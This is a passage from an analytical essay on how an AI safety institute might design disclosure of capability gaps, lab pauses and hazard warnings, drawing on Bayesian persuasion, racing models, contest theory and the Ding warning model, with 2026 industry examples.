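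They also give an example of an exception. A job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, and a recruiter can reject her or offer a short or a long contract. If she is qualified, the recruiter is indifferent or nearly indifferent between the two contracts. The candidate values the long contract at 1 and the short one at 0.1. If the recruiter is exactly indifferent and chooses the long contract, revealing the truth earns her 0.5 on average. But if he prefers the short one even slightly, no evidence will get her the long contract, and she can earn less than 0.1. The same could happen to an institute whose plan relied on a lab choosing full safety testing when it was exactly indifferent between that and a token effort.

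The example also shows the difference between two ways of choosing under uncertainty. A *max-min* sender chooses the signal with the best worst-case result. Here she fears that the long contract is unavailable, so she blurs the evidence to get the short one as often as possible, and gives up the 0.5 she could have earned from a more generous recruiter. A *regret-minimising* sender compares each signal with the best one she could have chosen had she known the truth, and picks the signal whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Full revelation looks much better by this standard, because it loses little if the long contract is unavailable and gains a great deal if it is available.

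*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) helps show how much an institute needs to know about a lab's payoffs. It studies a sender who wants a receiver to take a particular one of two actions but doesn't know the receiver's threshold for taking it. If the sender knows only which states make the receiver more willing, she can keep her regret to at most 1/e, or about 0.37, however many states there are. If she doesn't know even that, she can guarantee almost nothing when there are many states.

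The direction of the effect therefore matters more to an institute than the exact threshold. The institute can cope with not knowing how narrow a gap has to look before a lab rushes, but not knowing whether narrow or wide gaps cause rushing is a much more serious problem.

The guarantee is still weak. In the one-lab example, the lowest regret the institute can guarantee against every possible threshold is 0.37. To achieve it, the institute has to use a continuous range of grades instead of a pass mark, and a lab with a threshold of 0.5 would then rush 57% of the time, hardly better than under full publication. If the institute can establish that the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the pass mark of 33 limits its regret to about 0.13, and no signal can reduce that below 0.12. The institute therefore gains more from research that narrows the range of possible thresholds than from a more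 sophisticated signal.

### When news arrives from elsewhere

Labs also learn about each other from customers, former employees and public benchmarks. Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, consider a sender who has a best guess about what else the receiver will learn but doesn't fully trust it. Under their proposed rule, the sender first keeps only the signals that give the best possible guarantee if outside information arrives in the most damaging way. From these, she chooses the one that works best if her guess is right.

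A version of the prosecutor's problem illustrates the rule. The defendant is innocent with probability one-half, and guilty of a misdemeanour or a felony with probability one-quarter each. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least two-thirds, and gives the maximum sentence if a guilty defendant is at least as likely to have committed the felony as the misdemeanour. The ordinary solution clears half of the innocent defendants and labels everyone else guilty, so the average sentence is three-quarters of the maximum.

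Now suppose that a hostile witness may appear after the prosecutor has finished, and can occasionally reveal that a defendant committed a felony. In all other cases, the judge's belief in guilt falls just below two-thirds and she acquits. This tiny amount of extra information destroys almost all the benefit of the prosecutor's signal.

In Dworczak and Pavan's solution, the prosecutor identifies every innocent defendant but does not distinguish misdemeanours from felonies. This policy guarantees the prosecutor as much as full disclosure does, and if no witness appears, it yields an average sentence of half the maximum, which is more than full disclosure would yield. The prosecutor has to separate two states only if a witness could exploit uncertainty between them.

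With a pass mark of 20, as with the ordinary solution, accurate good news about one case can undo the reassurance in the others. The pass mark reassures A in 80 of 100 cases, 40 with a wide gap and 40 with a narrow one. If a news report correctly identifies one of the wide gaps, A's belief that the gap is narrow rises to 40/79, or 50.6%, in each of the other 79 cases, and A rushes in all of them.

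The pass mark of 33 is more resilient, because outsiders would have to identify more than a third of the wide gaps to undo it. But if they did, A would stay careful in only about 13 cases out of 100, compared with 40 under full publication. Dworczak and Pavan show that when there are only two states, either the ordinary best signal is already robust or full disclosure is the only robust solution. The one-lab example is the second case.

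The institute can still withhold exact scores. If it measures the gap from 0 to 100, it only has to disclose whether the gap is below 60, because A would rush at any gap below 60 and stay careful at any gap above it. A pass mark of 60 is therefore as robust as full publication and reveals much less.

Dworczak and Pavan allow for the most damaging news possible, which may be too pessimistic for an institute that knows roughly what outsiders can find out. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) describes a more flexible sender, who prepares for the worst of a set of more informative signals that she thinks might replace her own. For instance, if plausible leaks would reveal at most a quarter of the wide gaps, the pass mark of 33 would still limit rushing to 33%.

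### Test every policy against every plausible model

All these precautions assume that the institute is right about what makes labs rush. Suppose its notices go to a laggard that rushes when it thinks the gap is wide, as some experimental evidence tentatively suggests. If the laggard's payoffs are the reverse of A's, it rushes when its belief in a narrow gap is below 0.5. Silence then prevents all rushing, because the prior is 0.6. Full publication causes rushing in the 40% of cases where the gap is wide. The pass mark of 33, meant to be the safer signal, causes rushing 67% of the time, because every pass makes the lab think it has probably fallen far behind.

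An institute can find such problems in advance by listing the models it considers plausible and calculating how each policy would perform under each one. The table does this for the invented examples, using a 60% prior that the gap is narrow. In the row for labs that rush when unsure, a lab rushes at any belief between 0.2 and 0.8. The last row uses the two-lab example with complements, and its figures are the chance that both labs rush.

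| What is true | Silence | Full publication | Pass mark 20 | Pass mark 33 | Pass mark 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab rushes above 0.5, as assumed | 100% | 60% | 20% | 33% | 47% |
| Lab rushes above 0.45 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 33% | 47% |
| Lab rushes above 0.5, and a leak identifies one wide gap in ten | 96% | 60% | 96% | 33% | 47% |
| Lab rushes when it thinks the gap is wide | 0% | 40% | 0% or 80% | 67% | 53% |
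| Lab rushes when unsure | 100% | 0% | 80% | 67% | 53% |
| Two labs, each expecting the other to rush | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 47% |

The fourth row has two entries for the pass mark of 20 because a pass leaves the lab exactly indifferent between staying careful and rushing. The figure for rushing is zero if the lab stays careful and 80% if it is even slightly more inclined to rush.

The institute should reject the pass mark of 20, since it reliably wins only if the first row is exactly right. The margin in the pass mark of 33 protects against a wrong threshold and a small leak, but not against two labs that expect each other to rush.

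The choice between the remaining policies depends on how the institute treats its uncertainty. The pass mark of 47 has the best worst case, at 53%. Full publication has the lowest maximum regret, because it is at most 40 percentage points worse than the best signal for the true model, while the pass mark of 47 can be 53 points worse.

If the institute can attach probabilities to the models, it can compare the average amount of rushing under each policy instead. For a single lab, let x be the probability of the model in which it rushes when the gap seems narrow, y the probability of the model in which it rushes when the gap seems wide, and z the probability of the model in which it rushes when unsure. The pass mark of 33 then beats full publication only if x is greater than y + 2.5z, and silence beats full publication only if y is greater than x + 2.5z. With x at 60%, y at 20% and z at 20%,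 full publication is better than either. If further research reduced z to 10% and raised x to 70%, the pass mark of 33 would produce the least rushing of the three.

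## Decide what to reveal as the race goes on

Each policy in that table is a single report, after which the labs act once. In a real race they act repeatedly and can respond to each other. An institute can therefore report conduct as well as capability, for example by announcing that a lab has paused its largest training run.

A lab's conduct, unlike the capability gap, can change in response to the reporting rule. The gap exists before the institute reports on it, but a lab may choose to pause because it knows the institute will report the pause.

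*Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) shows how much this matters with a small abstract game whose payoffs could describe two labs. Lab A chooses first, and the first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cannot see A's choice, then whatever B does, A earns one more point by racing than by pausing, so both race and each earns 1. If the institute reports A's choice, B pauses if A paused and races if A raced. A then does better by pausing, so both pause and each earns 2.

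An institute that cared only about A's payoff would report less. It would toss a coin to decide whether A should pause or race, tell A the result privately, and tell B only whether A complied. When B hears that A complied, it thinks A is equally likely to have paused or raced, and that chance of a pause is just high enough to make B pause. A's average payoff is 2.5 and B's is 1. A regulator that wants restraint should prefer the plain report, because under the coin toss A races half the time.

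Makris and Renou extend Bayes correlated equilibrium to such games by letting the designer make a new recommendation at every point, based on what the players have done so far. A designer who gave each lab a complete plan at the start could not get either to pause, because B's instructions could not change if A disobeyed.

### What instant news of a stop can achieve

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have written two papers on when competing AI firms would hold back. In *Racing to Ruin*, they recall that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh use a model to study how far information could solve this problem.

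In the model, two firms each advance their technology by one unit per unit of time until they stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at a rate λ, which stays the same or rises as the technology advances. Firms don't choose a separate level of safety effort, so rushing here means continuing to advance.

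Consider a firm whose rival has already stopped. If it stops too, it earns its current profit π forever, which is worth π/r at a discount rate of r. If it continues for a short time dt, its profit grows by a fraction G·dt, but disaster strikes with probability λ·dt. Continuing is worth

(π/r) × [1 + (G − λ)dt],

so the firm should continue as long as profit grows proportionally faster than the disaster rate. The threshold τᴿ is the first moment at which G is no greater than λ for two firms that are level.

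If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond τᴿ. If both are still active at that point and one stops, the other has nothing more to gain by advancing alone, so it stops too. The first firm can foresee this, so it knows stopping will end the race rather than just hand over the lead. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, because each one that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice.

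This ceiling can still be dangerously high. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's prize grows at a rate of 0.3 with its own technology, and the firm's share of it depends on its lead. With a disaster rate of 0.2e^(0.4t) and a moderately strong effect of the lead, the ceiling τᴿ is about 3.5, and the chance of disaster before the firms reach it is 78%. If the firms could bind themselves to stop together, they would choose a technology level of about 1.0, where the chance is 22%. Without that commitment, they go further because each counts the share it would take from its rival as a gain, although the two gains cancel out when both advance.

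An early pause by one firm would help somewhat. If one stopped at 1.0, the other would continue alone to about 2.3, and the total chance of disaster would be 54%. But while instant news can get both firms to stop, it doesn't make them want to stop early. In the equilibrium that the paper plots for these values, each firm prefers to wait until 3.5.

The result also depends on whether firms can restart after stopping and whether the danger continues once they stop. If firms can restart, the threat of renewed racing can support an earlier stop, but it can also keep them racing beyond τᴿ. If the technology remains dangerous after everyone has stopped, the stopping condition becomes G ≤ λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the danger grows. In the example above, G is 0.8 for level firms and the right-hand side stays below 0.4, so the condition never holds. Firms that already face a severe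 risk have less future profit to protect, so a little extra danger deters them less.

### When the news arrives late

In practice, a firm learns of its rival's pause only after a delay. *Racing to Ruin* next models this delay as random with an average of 1/ω, so a higher ω means faster detection. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses profit to its rival, which is still advancing, and the disaster risk continues. A firm that has heard nothing also cannot tell whether its rival is still advancing or has stopped.

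The paper works this out for firms that are already past the point where they should stop. Profits are e^(αx − βy), where x is a firm's own technology and y is its rival's, and the disaster rate λ is constant and greater than α. Per unit of current profit, a joint stop is worth 1/r, racing forever is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β), and stopping without the rival ever noticing is worth 1/(r + λ + β). If ω is below

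rα / (λ − α + β),

there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, so disaster is certain. Above that level, every equilibrium ends the race eventually.

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the three payoffs are 10, 1.18 and 0.74, and the critical average delay is 15 units of time. These firms can tolerate such slow news because racing is extraordinarily dangerous, with a 63% chance of disaster in every unit of time. (The values break a condition stated in the paper, that r should exceed α − β, but every payoff used here remains finite.)

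Even when stopping is certain, each firm would rather stop second. The firm that waits gains roughly (α + β)/(rω) because it keeps advancing until it learns that its rival has stopped. While both wait, each firm loses about (λ − α + β)/r per unit of time. Faster detection shrinks the gain in proportion to 1/ω but leaves the rate of loss unchanged, so the firms give up sooner. On average, the leading technology overshoots τᴿ by an amount of order 1/ω.

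The paper gives a formula for the largest possible average overshoot. If one unit of time is a year, the formula covers this example only when the average delay in news is below about 20 days. The average overshoot is at most five months if the average delay is a week, and at most 15 days if it is a day.

### When faster news does harm

So far, each firm has known that its rival will respond rationally. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm is rational with probability p and otherwise too stubborn ever to stop. They measure trust by the odds p/(1 − p) and find three cases. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With medium trust, two rational firms may stop immediately, but they may also race forever. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper bound in every equilibrium, and the bound falls as trust grows.

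Faster detection moves the boundaries between these zones in opposite directions, because firms can stop together or one after the other. If both plan to stop on a known date, either can keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. Faster detection means a firm gives up less by waiting, which undermines the joint stop. If one firm stops first, faster detection leads a rational rival to follow sooner, which makes stopping first more attractive.

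Suppose the trust odds are 0.09, so each firm thinks its rival has about an 8% chance of being rational. With the payoffs above, that is enough for both firms to stop if news takes three units of time to arrive on average. A firm that waits for confirmation gains 0.40 on average from protection against a stubborn rival, but loses 0.44 because the race with a rational rival ends later. If news takes only one unit, the gain is still 0.40 but the loss falls to 0.26, so both firms wait and neither stops.

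| Average delay before news of a stop | What two rational firms do at trust odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Stop immediately or race forever |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 | Race forever |
| Less than 0.56 | Stop with some probability in every equilibrium |

An institute that cut the delay from three units to one would therefore destroy the good equilibrium without creating another. It would have to cut the delay below 0.56 units to get even a partial recovery. At these odds, instant news guarantees only that two rational firms race forever at most 30% of the time. If each firm had a 50% chance of being rational, an average delay of a twelfth of a unit would lower that limit to 0.3%.

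A designer who assumes the worst equilibrium has less reason to worry about speeding up the news, because labs could already have raced forever under slow detection. Whichever equilibrium the designer assumes, an institute can also work on trust between labs. A record of which labs have paused when they said they would is evidence about whether a rival would ever stop.

### Slowing down without stopping

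The second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, gives firms more options by letting each choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, so if the leader pauses there, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up.

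The paper focuses on two patterns of behaviour. Under *racing*, both firms always go at full speed. Under *pacing*, firms that are level on the threshold advance together at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to wait or press ahead. The *effective hazard* is the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the true rate, which may rise.

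Two comparisons determine when each pattern is an equilibrium. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so a joint race is worthwhile if the effective hazard is below that figure. If a firm's rival always races, the rival's growth is the same whatever the firm does. Slowing down then reduces the firm's growth by (1 − g)α, so it slows down only if the hazard exceeds that amount.

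| Effective hazard | Equilibrium behaviour | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

These regions apply to firms that respond only to current capabilities and the state of safety. If firms can also respond to past behaviour, the threat of racing forever after any breach can sustain pacing whenever the hazard is at or above the lower cutoff, as long as it never rises above the upper one.

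News about a rival can have the largest effect in the middle region. In the paper's example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and r is 3. Two level firms each earn 0.400 per unit of current profit by pacing and 0.345 by racing. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race forever. If it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, it earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it never slows down. The leader therefore keeps racing, although slowing down would reduce its earnings by only 1.5%.

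Because that loss is small, the leader needs little reassurance. If the rival starts pacing after it catches up, the leader earns 0.370. A leader that can immediately see which kind of rival it faces should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance of meeting the cooperative kind.

Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. But when danger rises steadily with distance above the threshold, the racing equilibrium still exists even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

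### Why hidden internal models make pacing harder

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a lag L between internal development and deployment. A model earns profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when its developer deploys it. A firm that breaks the pace can therefore build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. The rival can't then take that lead away, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

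The firms cannot sustain pacing if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, however short the lag, but they can sustain it with any lag if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. If the hazard is between the two cutoffs and stays below the upper one at every distance, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than a critical value. The table applies the paper's formula to the values above, with a constant hazard.

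| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing | Hidden lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 or more | Any | Any |

The units don't convert naturally into months, but the results show a pattern. Greater danger makes the race that follows a breach worse for firms, so they will keep pacing despite a larger hidden lead. When the danger is moderate, pacing requires that firms learn of a breach almost immediately. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so quick disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

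The paper suggests that firms could shorten the lag by letting an embedded evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress. For a regulator, this means a report on released models may come too late, however fast the institute publishes it. Reporting needs to follow the models that labs are still developing.

In the paper's model, level firms are the best placed to pace themselves, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know they are level abandon safety entirely. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, while the paper's firms can speed up as soon as they see a rival do so. News that two labs are level is therefore more dangerous when neither can observe what the other does next.

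### Reports of progress during a contest

An institute could also publish regular updates on how far each lab has got. Research on contests offers less clear guidance on this, partly because most of it is about how to increase effort.

*Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, studies two competitors who must complete two stages, the first of which may be impossible. When one learns that the other has completed the first stage, it is encouraged to know that the stage is possible but discouraged to know that it is behind. While neither succeeds, both come to doubt that the stage is possible, and they do so faster if they can see each other's results. Suppose both start with a 20% belief that the first stage is possible and, if it is, each would complete it at a rate of 2 per unit of time. After a quarter of a unit without success, their belief falls to 8% if they can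 see each other's results, but only to about 13% if they cannot.

A public leaderboard therefore makes both competitors give up on a doubtful project sooner. Bimpikis and colleagues compare a leaderboard with complete silence about the first stage, using the same expected prize budget and a final prize large enough to keep the laggard in the race. Someone is more likely to complete the project under silence, but if the project is completed, it is completed sooner with a leaderboard. A regulator that fears a particular capability would have to choose between making it less likely and delaying it.

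The best schedule they find for raising effort starts with silence. The organiser then announces any progress so far and reports further progress as it happens. This schedule always beats immediate disclosure when the budgets and final prizes are equal, and it beats complete silence if the first stage looks sufficiently unlikely and the second is very slow. A cautious institute might adopt the same schedule because it wants time to check its results, and so encourage the effort it hoped to prevent.

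Delay serves a similar purpose in *Optimal Feedback in Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2022). In one of its effort-maximising designs, competitors learn of their own success immediately but hear about their rivals only at the end of each fixed cycle, so that bad news does not discourage them. Reporting a rival's success promptly would presumably reduce effort in such a contest. But the organiser also sets the prize shares and the closing date, which an institute that controls only information cannot do.

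In other contests, feedback makes no difference to total effort. Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, study two players who bid in two stages for a prize worth 1. The higher total bid wins, and both players pay their bids. If one player bids 0.3 in the first stage and the other bids nothing, each has a 30% chance of adding nothing in the second stage. On average, the first player still bids 0.545 in total and the other 0.455, which add up to the value of the prize. Every feedback policy the theory covers leads to the same average total. In the paper's experiment, people bid too much under all four policies tested, and total bids did not differ significantly between policies.

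The number of competitors also matters when reports reveal earlier effort. *Optimal Sequential Contests* studies contests in which each player chooses its effort only once. In the standard version with two identical players, hiding earlier effort makes no difference. With three, total effort is 67% of the prize if each player's effort is hidden and 79% if each player sees the effort of those before it. This result is not a reason to avoid announcing that a player has stopped for good, because that player no longer makes any effort that could discourage later ones.

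A leader's effort discourages its rival in some contests but not in others. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, find that an organiser who wants more effort should withhold information if the leader's effort makes the laggard's less effective, and disclose everything if the leader's effort makes the laggard's more effective. They add that the first case is built into standard lottery contests. An institute that based its policy on such a contest could withhold information when it should disclose it, or the reverse.

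### Reporting a pause without the score

The theoretical case for publishing news promptly is stronger when the news is that a rival has paused. That case comes mainly from two models by the same pair of economists, but the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players appeared to copy their rivals, is consistent with it. The institute can report a pause without revealing the capability gap by stating what the lab has stopped doing, when it stopped and how the institute checked, and leaving out the lab's test scores.

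The reason for a pause can still reveal the score. If labs pause only when a model passes a known danger threshold, A can infer from an announcement of B's pause that B has reached that threshold. A could then learn both that B is close and that B has stopped advancing. The institute can avoid this by agreeing on the date of a pause in advance, so that the announcement shows only that B paused as agreed.

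Capability tests are useful even if the institute never publishes the results. It could test each lab's internal models every week and announce only whether the lab has kept to an agreed pace. If both labs are meant to follow the same path, announcing that both have kept to it reveals that they are level. But it also gives evidence that neither is speeding up, which publishing two equal scores would not.

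A prompt reporting rule also makes silence informative. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B stopped today, and that otherwise B will continue. If news of a stop takes a week on average to arrive, then after three weeks without news, A's belief that B has stopped falls from 50% to 5%. Slow inspections could therefore lead A to conclude that B is still racing when it has stopped. The institute should say when a check is still under way, or announce results on fixed dates so that A draws no conclusion from silence between them.

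Timing also matters when a pause ends. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the prospect of a quick response can keep a firm from breaking the pace when the hazard is moderate. An institute that announces pauses immediately but takes months to report that a lab has resumed would encourage rivals to stop while letting the first lab to restart gain a hidden lead.

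## Obtain the results from developers who have reasons to hide them

An institute can report a score or confirm a pause only if it has the relevant information, and the labs hold most of it. They test models that nobody outside has seen, and they choose which results to share unless the law requires disclosure. The designs so far have assumed that the institute can measure the capability gap for itself. If the labs that are furthest ahead are also the most likely to withhold results, the institute will misjudge the gap and set the wrong pass marks.

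### When silence gives a seller away

In theory, a seller who can prove the truth has trouble profiting from hiding it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box that may hold from 0 to 100 apples. He knows the number and can reveal as much or as little as he likes, but cannot lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. He therefore does best by stating the true number.

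Economists call this *unravelling*. Suppose labs test how well their safeguards resist attack, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the public assumes a silent lab has the average score of all silent labs. If every lab is silent, that average is 50, so labs above 50 publish. The average among the rest falls to 25, so labs above 25 publish too, and so on down to zero.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) finds the same outcome when a salesman chooses which data to show a buyer. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, but neither condition holds for AI labs.

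Costs alone stop the process only among the lowest-scoring labs. If publishing costs a lab the equivalent of 10 points, labs scoring below 20 stay silent, because the public credits silent labs with 10 points and these labs would have less than that left after paying to publish.

Competitive losses do more damage because they can keep the best labs from publishing. Suppose that publishing a score above 80 also helps rivals enough to reduce the lab's payoff by another 60 points. The top fifth of labs now stay silent, which raises the public's estimate of any silent lab, so many weaker labs stay silent too. Only labs scoring between about 54 and 80 publish, and the public estimates a silent lab's score at 44. An institute that treated silence as proof of a bad result would be wrong about many of the strongest labs.

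*Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) argues that a firm may also stay silent because it does not know what its audience wants to hear. It cites a study in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while other fairly well-rated restaurants disclosed theirs to stand out from lower-rated ones. A lab has a similar problem if the same result would impress its investors but alarm its regulator.

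There is also direct evidence that competition discourages disclosure. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (Kao, 2025) found that drug companies became 13% less likely to report their own clinical trial results when a competitor's drug won approval.

### A warning that a rival can also read

Ding examines a harder case, in which a lab wants to warn the public about a danger but fears what a rival will infer. In the model, Lab A completes a safety evaluation and privately learns whether it has proof of a dangerous capability, whether its research is advanced, and how much it would cost to report the danger, including work such as independent checks and removing sensitive details.

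In Ding's numerical example, 20% of evaluations find a hazard. Labs that find one are advanced 70% of the time, compared with 10% for labs that don't. The reporting cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 12.

If A has found a hazard, it can issue a public warning or stay silent. The warning proves that the hazard exists but reveals nothing directly about A's progress. Defenders respond by patching software or tightening access, which lowers the chance of an industry-wide accident by 3 percentage points. Lab B sees whether A has issued a warning, then either keeps to its planned schedule or makes its next research investment early. If the hazard is real, investing early raises the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points.

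B gains 10 from accelerating if A is advanced, because B can still catch up and contest the market, and gains nothing if A is not. Accelerating also reduces B's payoff by 3, or by 6 once a warning has confirmed the hazard. After a warning, B therefore accelerates only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that A is advanced. If every lab with a hazard reported it, that chance would be 70%, and B would always accelerate.

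A's return from issuing a warning, b, is the value to A of better defences plus any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. If B accelerates, an advanced A loses 3 and a less advanced A loses 1. Let x be the probability that B accelerates after a warning. An advanced lab reports if its cost of doing so is below b − 3x, and a less advanced lab reports if that cost is below b − x.

Suppose b is 4. If B never accelerated, both kinds of lab would report equally often, and a warning would imply a 70% chance that A was advanced, so B would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated, advanced labs would report only when the cost was below 1, and other labs only when it was below 3. A warning would then imply only a 44% chance that A was advanced, so B would lose by accelerating.

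The equilibrium lies between these cases. B accelerates after 60.6% of warnings, which deters just enough advanced labs from reporting to leave B at its 60% threshold. Among labs that have found a hazard, 18.2% of the advanced ones report it, compared with 28.3% of the others, because advanced labs have a more valuable lead to lose.

### Rewards can bring in reports and speed up the race

A regulator might try to get more warnings by rewarding them. The table shows the effect in Ding's example, where b is the sum of A's own interest in better defences, worth 0.75, and an outside reward.

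| Return to reporting, b | Advanced labs reporting a hazard | Other labs reporting a hazard | Warnings followed by acceleration | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no reward) | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 11.3% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +0.077 |

These changes are small compared with the 3.6% accident risk without warnings. The numbers are illustrative, so the pattern matters more than the amounts. A reports too little because it ignores harm to everyone else, so a modest reward for reporting lowers risk. Beyond a return of 2.475, the extra acceleration outweighs the benefit of extra warnings, and beyond 4.95 the world would be safer with no public warnings.

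In this model, voluntary warnings always lower the risk if A gets no outside reward for giving them. A's only reason to warn is then to improve defences, so it warns only if better defences reduce its risk of an accident by more than B's response raises it. Ding notes that warnings are no longer guaranteed to lower the risk if they protect mainly A's own users while the resulting acceleration endangers other people.

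An institute could miss the harm from a generous reward. Until b reaches 6.6, B's belief that a lab issuing a warning is advanced stays at 60%. If the institute checked whether the warnings were accurate, or whether they came from a different mix of labs, it would see no change. Meanwhile, doubling the return would double both the number of warnings and the share that lead to acceleration, so acceleration would become four times as common.

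### Add a confidential channel

Now suppose that A can instead report the hazard confidentially to defenders. B never learns of the report, but it reaches fewer defenders than a public warning would, so the accident risk falls by 2 points instead of 3. With the same outside reward as before, A's return is 3.75 from a confidential report and 4 from a public warning.

An advanced lab gains an extra 0.25 by going public but loses 3 if B accelerates. The gain equals the expected loss when B accelerates after one in 12 public warnings (8.3%). If B accelerated more often, every advanced lab would choose confidentiality. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced labs, and B would have no reason to respond to them. If B accelerated less often, every advanced lab that reported would do so publicly, and B would always want to accelerate.

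About a third of the advanced labs that report now do so confidentially, and more labs of both kinds report. Acceleration per public warning falls from 60.6% to 8.3%, while the reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points.

Part of this result holds even if labs settle on a worse equilibrium. At these values, there is one in which nobody warns publicly because B would take any public warning as a sign of an advanced lab. Labs that report do so confidentially, and the risk falls by 0.125 points, still about five times the reduction from public warnings alone. With only a public channel and no outside reward, no lab warns at all in the equivalent bad equilibrium.

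No one uses the confidential channel if public warnings bring much larger rewards. In the example, advanced labs ignore it if going public is worth over 1.8 more than reporting confidentially. A regulator that praises public warnings should therefore give similar credit for confidential ones. It also has to prevent leaks, which cannot happen in the model.

### The lead must still be open to challenge

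Ding's results depend mainly on the assumption that B can still catch up with A. Under that assumption, news that A is advanced makes catching up more valuable to B. If B could no longer catch up, the same news would discourage B, so advanced labs would have a reason to reveal their progress.

Public warnings are dangerous only if the rival also cares little enough about an accident. B's loss from an accident is 100 in the example, and a fairly small increase, to 125, would remove the danger. B would then accelerate only if it were at least 70% sure that A was advanced, and a warning could never make it surer than that. B would therefore not accelerate after any warning, a third of all labs with a hazard would report it at b = 4, and public warnings would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points.

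Other assumptions matter less. If potential rivals have different costs of accelerating, B's belief after a warning rises slightly with the reward instead of staying fixed, but larger rewards still produce more warnings and more acceleration. The model also has only one round, so B never issues warnings of its own.

### Two episodes from 2026

Ding opens with the Claude Mythos Preview warning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies and over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, but did not plan to make the model generally available. For many unpatched flaws, it published a cryptographic hash of the details, a kind of digital fingerprint that will let others confirm later what Anthropic knew without revealing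 it now.

The announcement gave a safety warning, but Anthropic also described the model's scores on a variety of coding tasks as the highest yet. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a government evaluation, later gave rivals further evidence by describing the model as "a step up over previous frontier models". Competitors therefore had more to go on than B in Ding's model, who must infer a rival's progress from the hazard alone.

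A week after the warning, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, and wider access for verified defenders. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to the warning, but the programme had begun in February and the announcement does not mention Anthropic. Giving defenders better tools is also different from speeding up dangerous research.

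Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that, by June, sceptics were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. This suggests that Anthropic's lead was contestable, but it doesn't show that the warning helped OpenAI catch up sooner.

Ding's other episode, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, is clearer evidence that news of progress can redirect research. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics. It launched an effort on all the unsolved problems, citing the rumours and a sudden improvement in a model it had been training since 28 August. It concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after its agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations.

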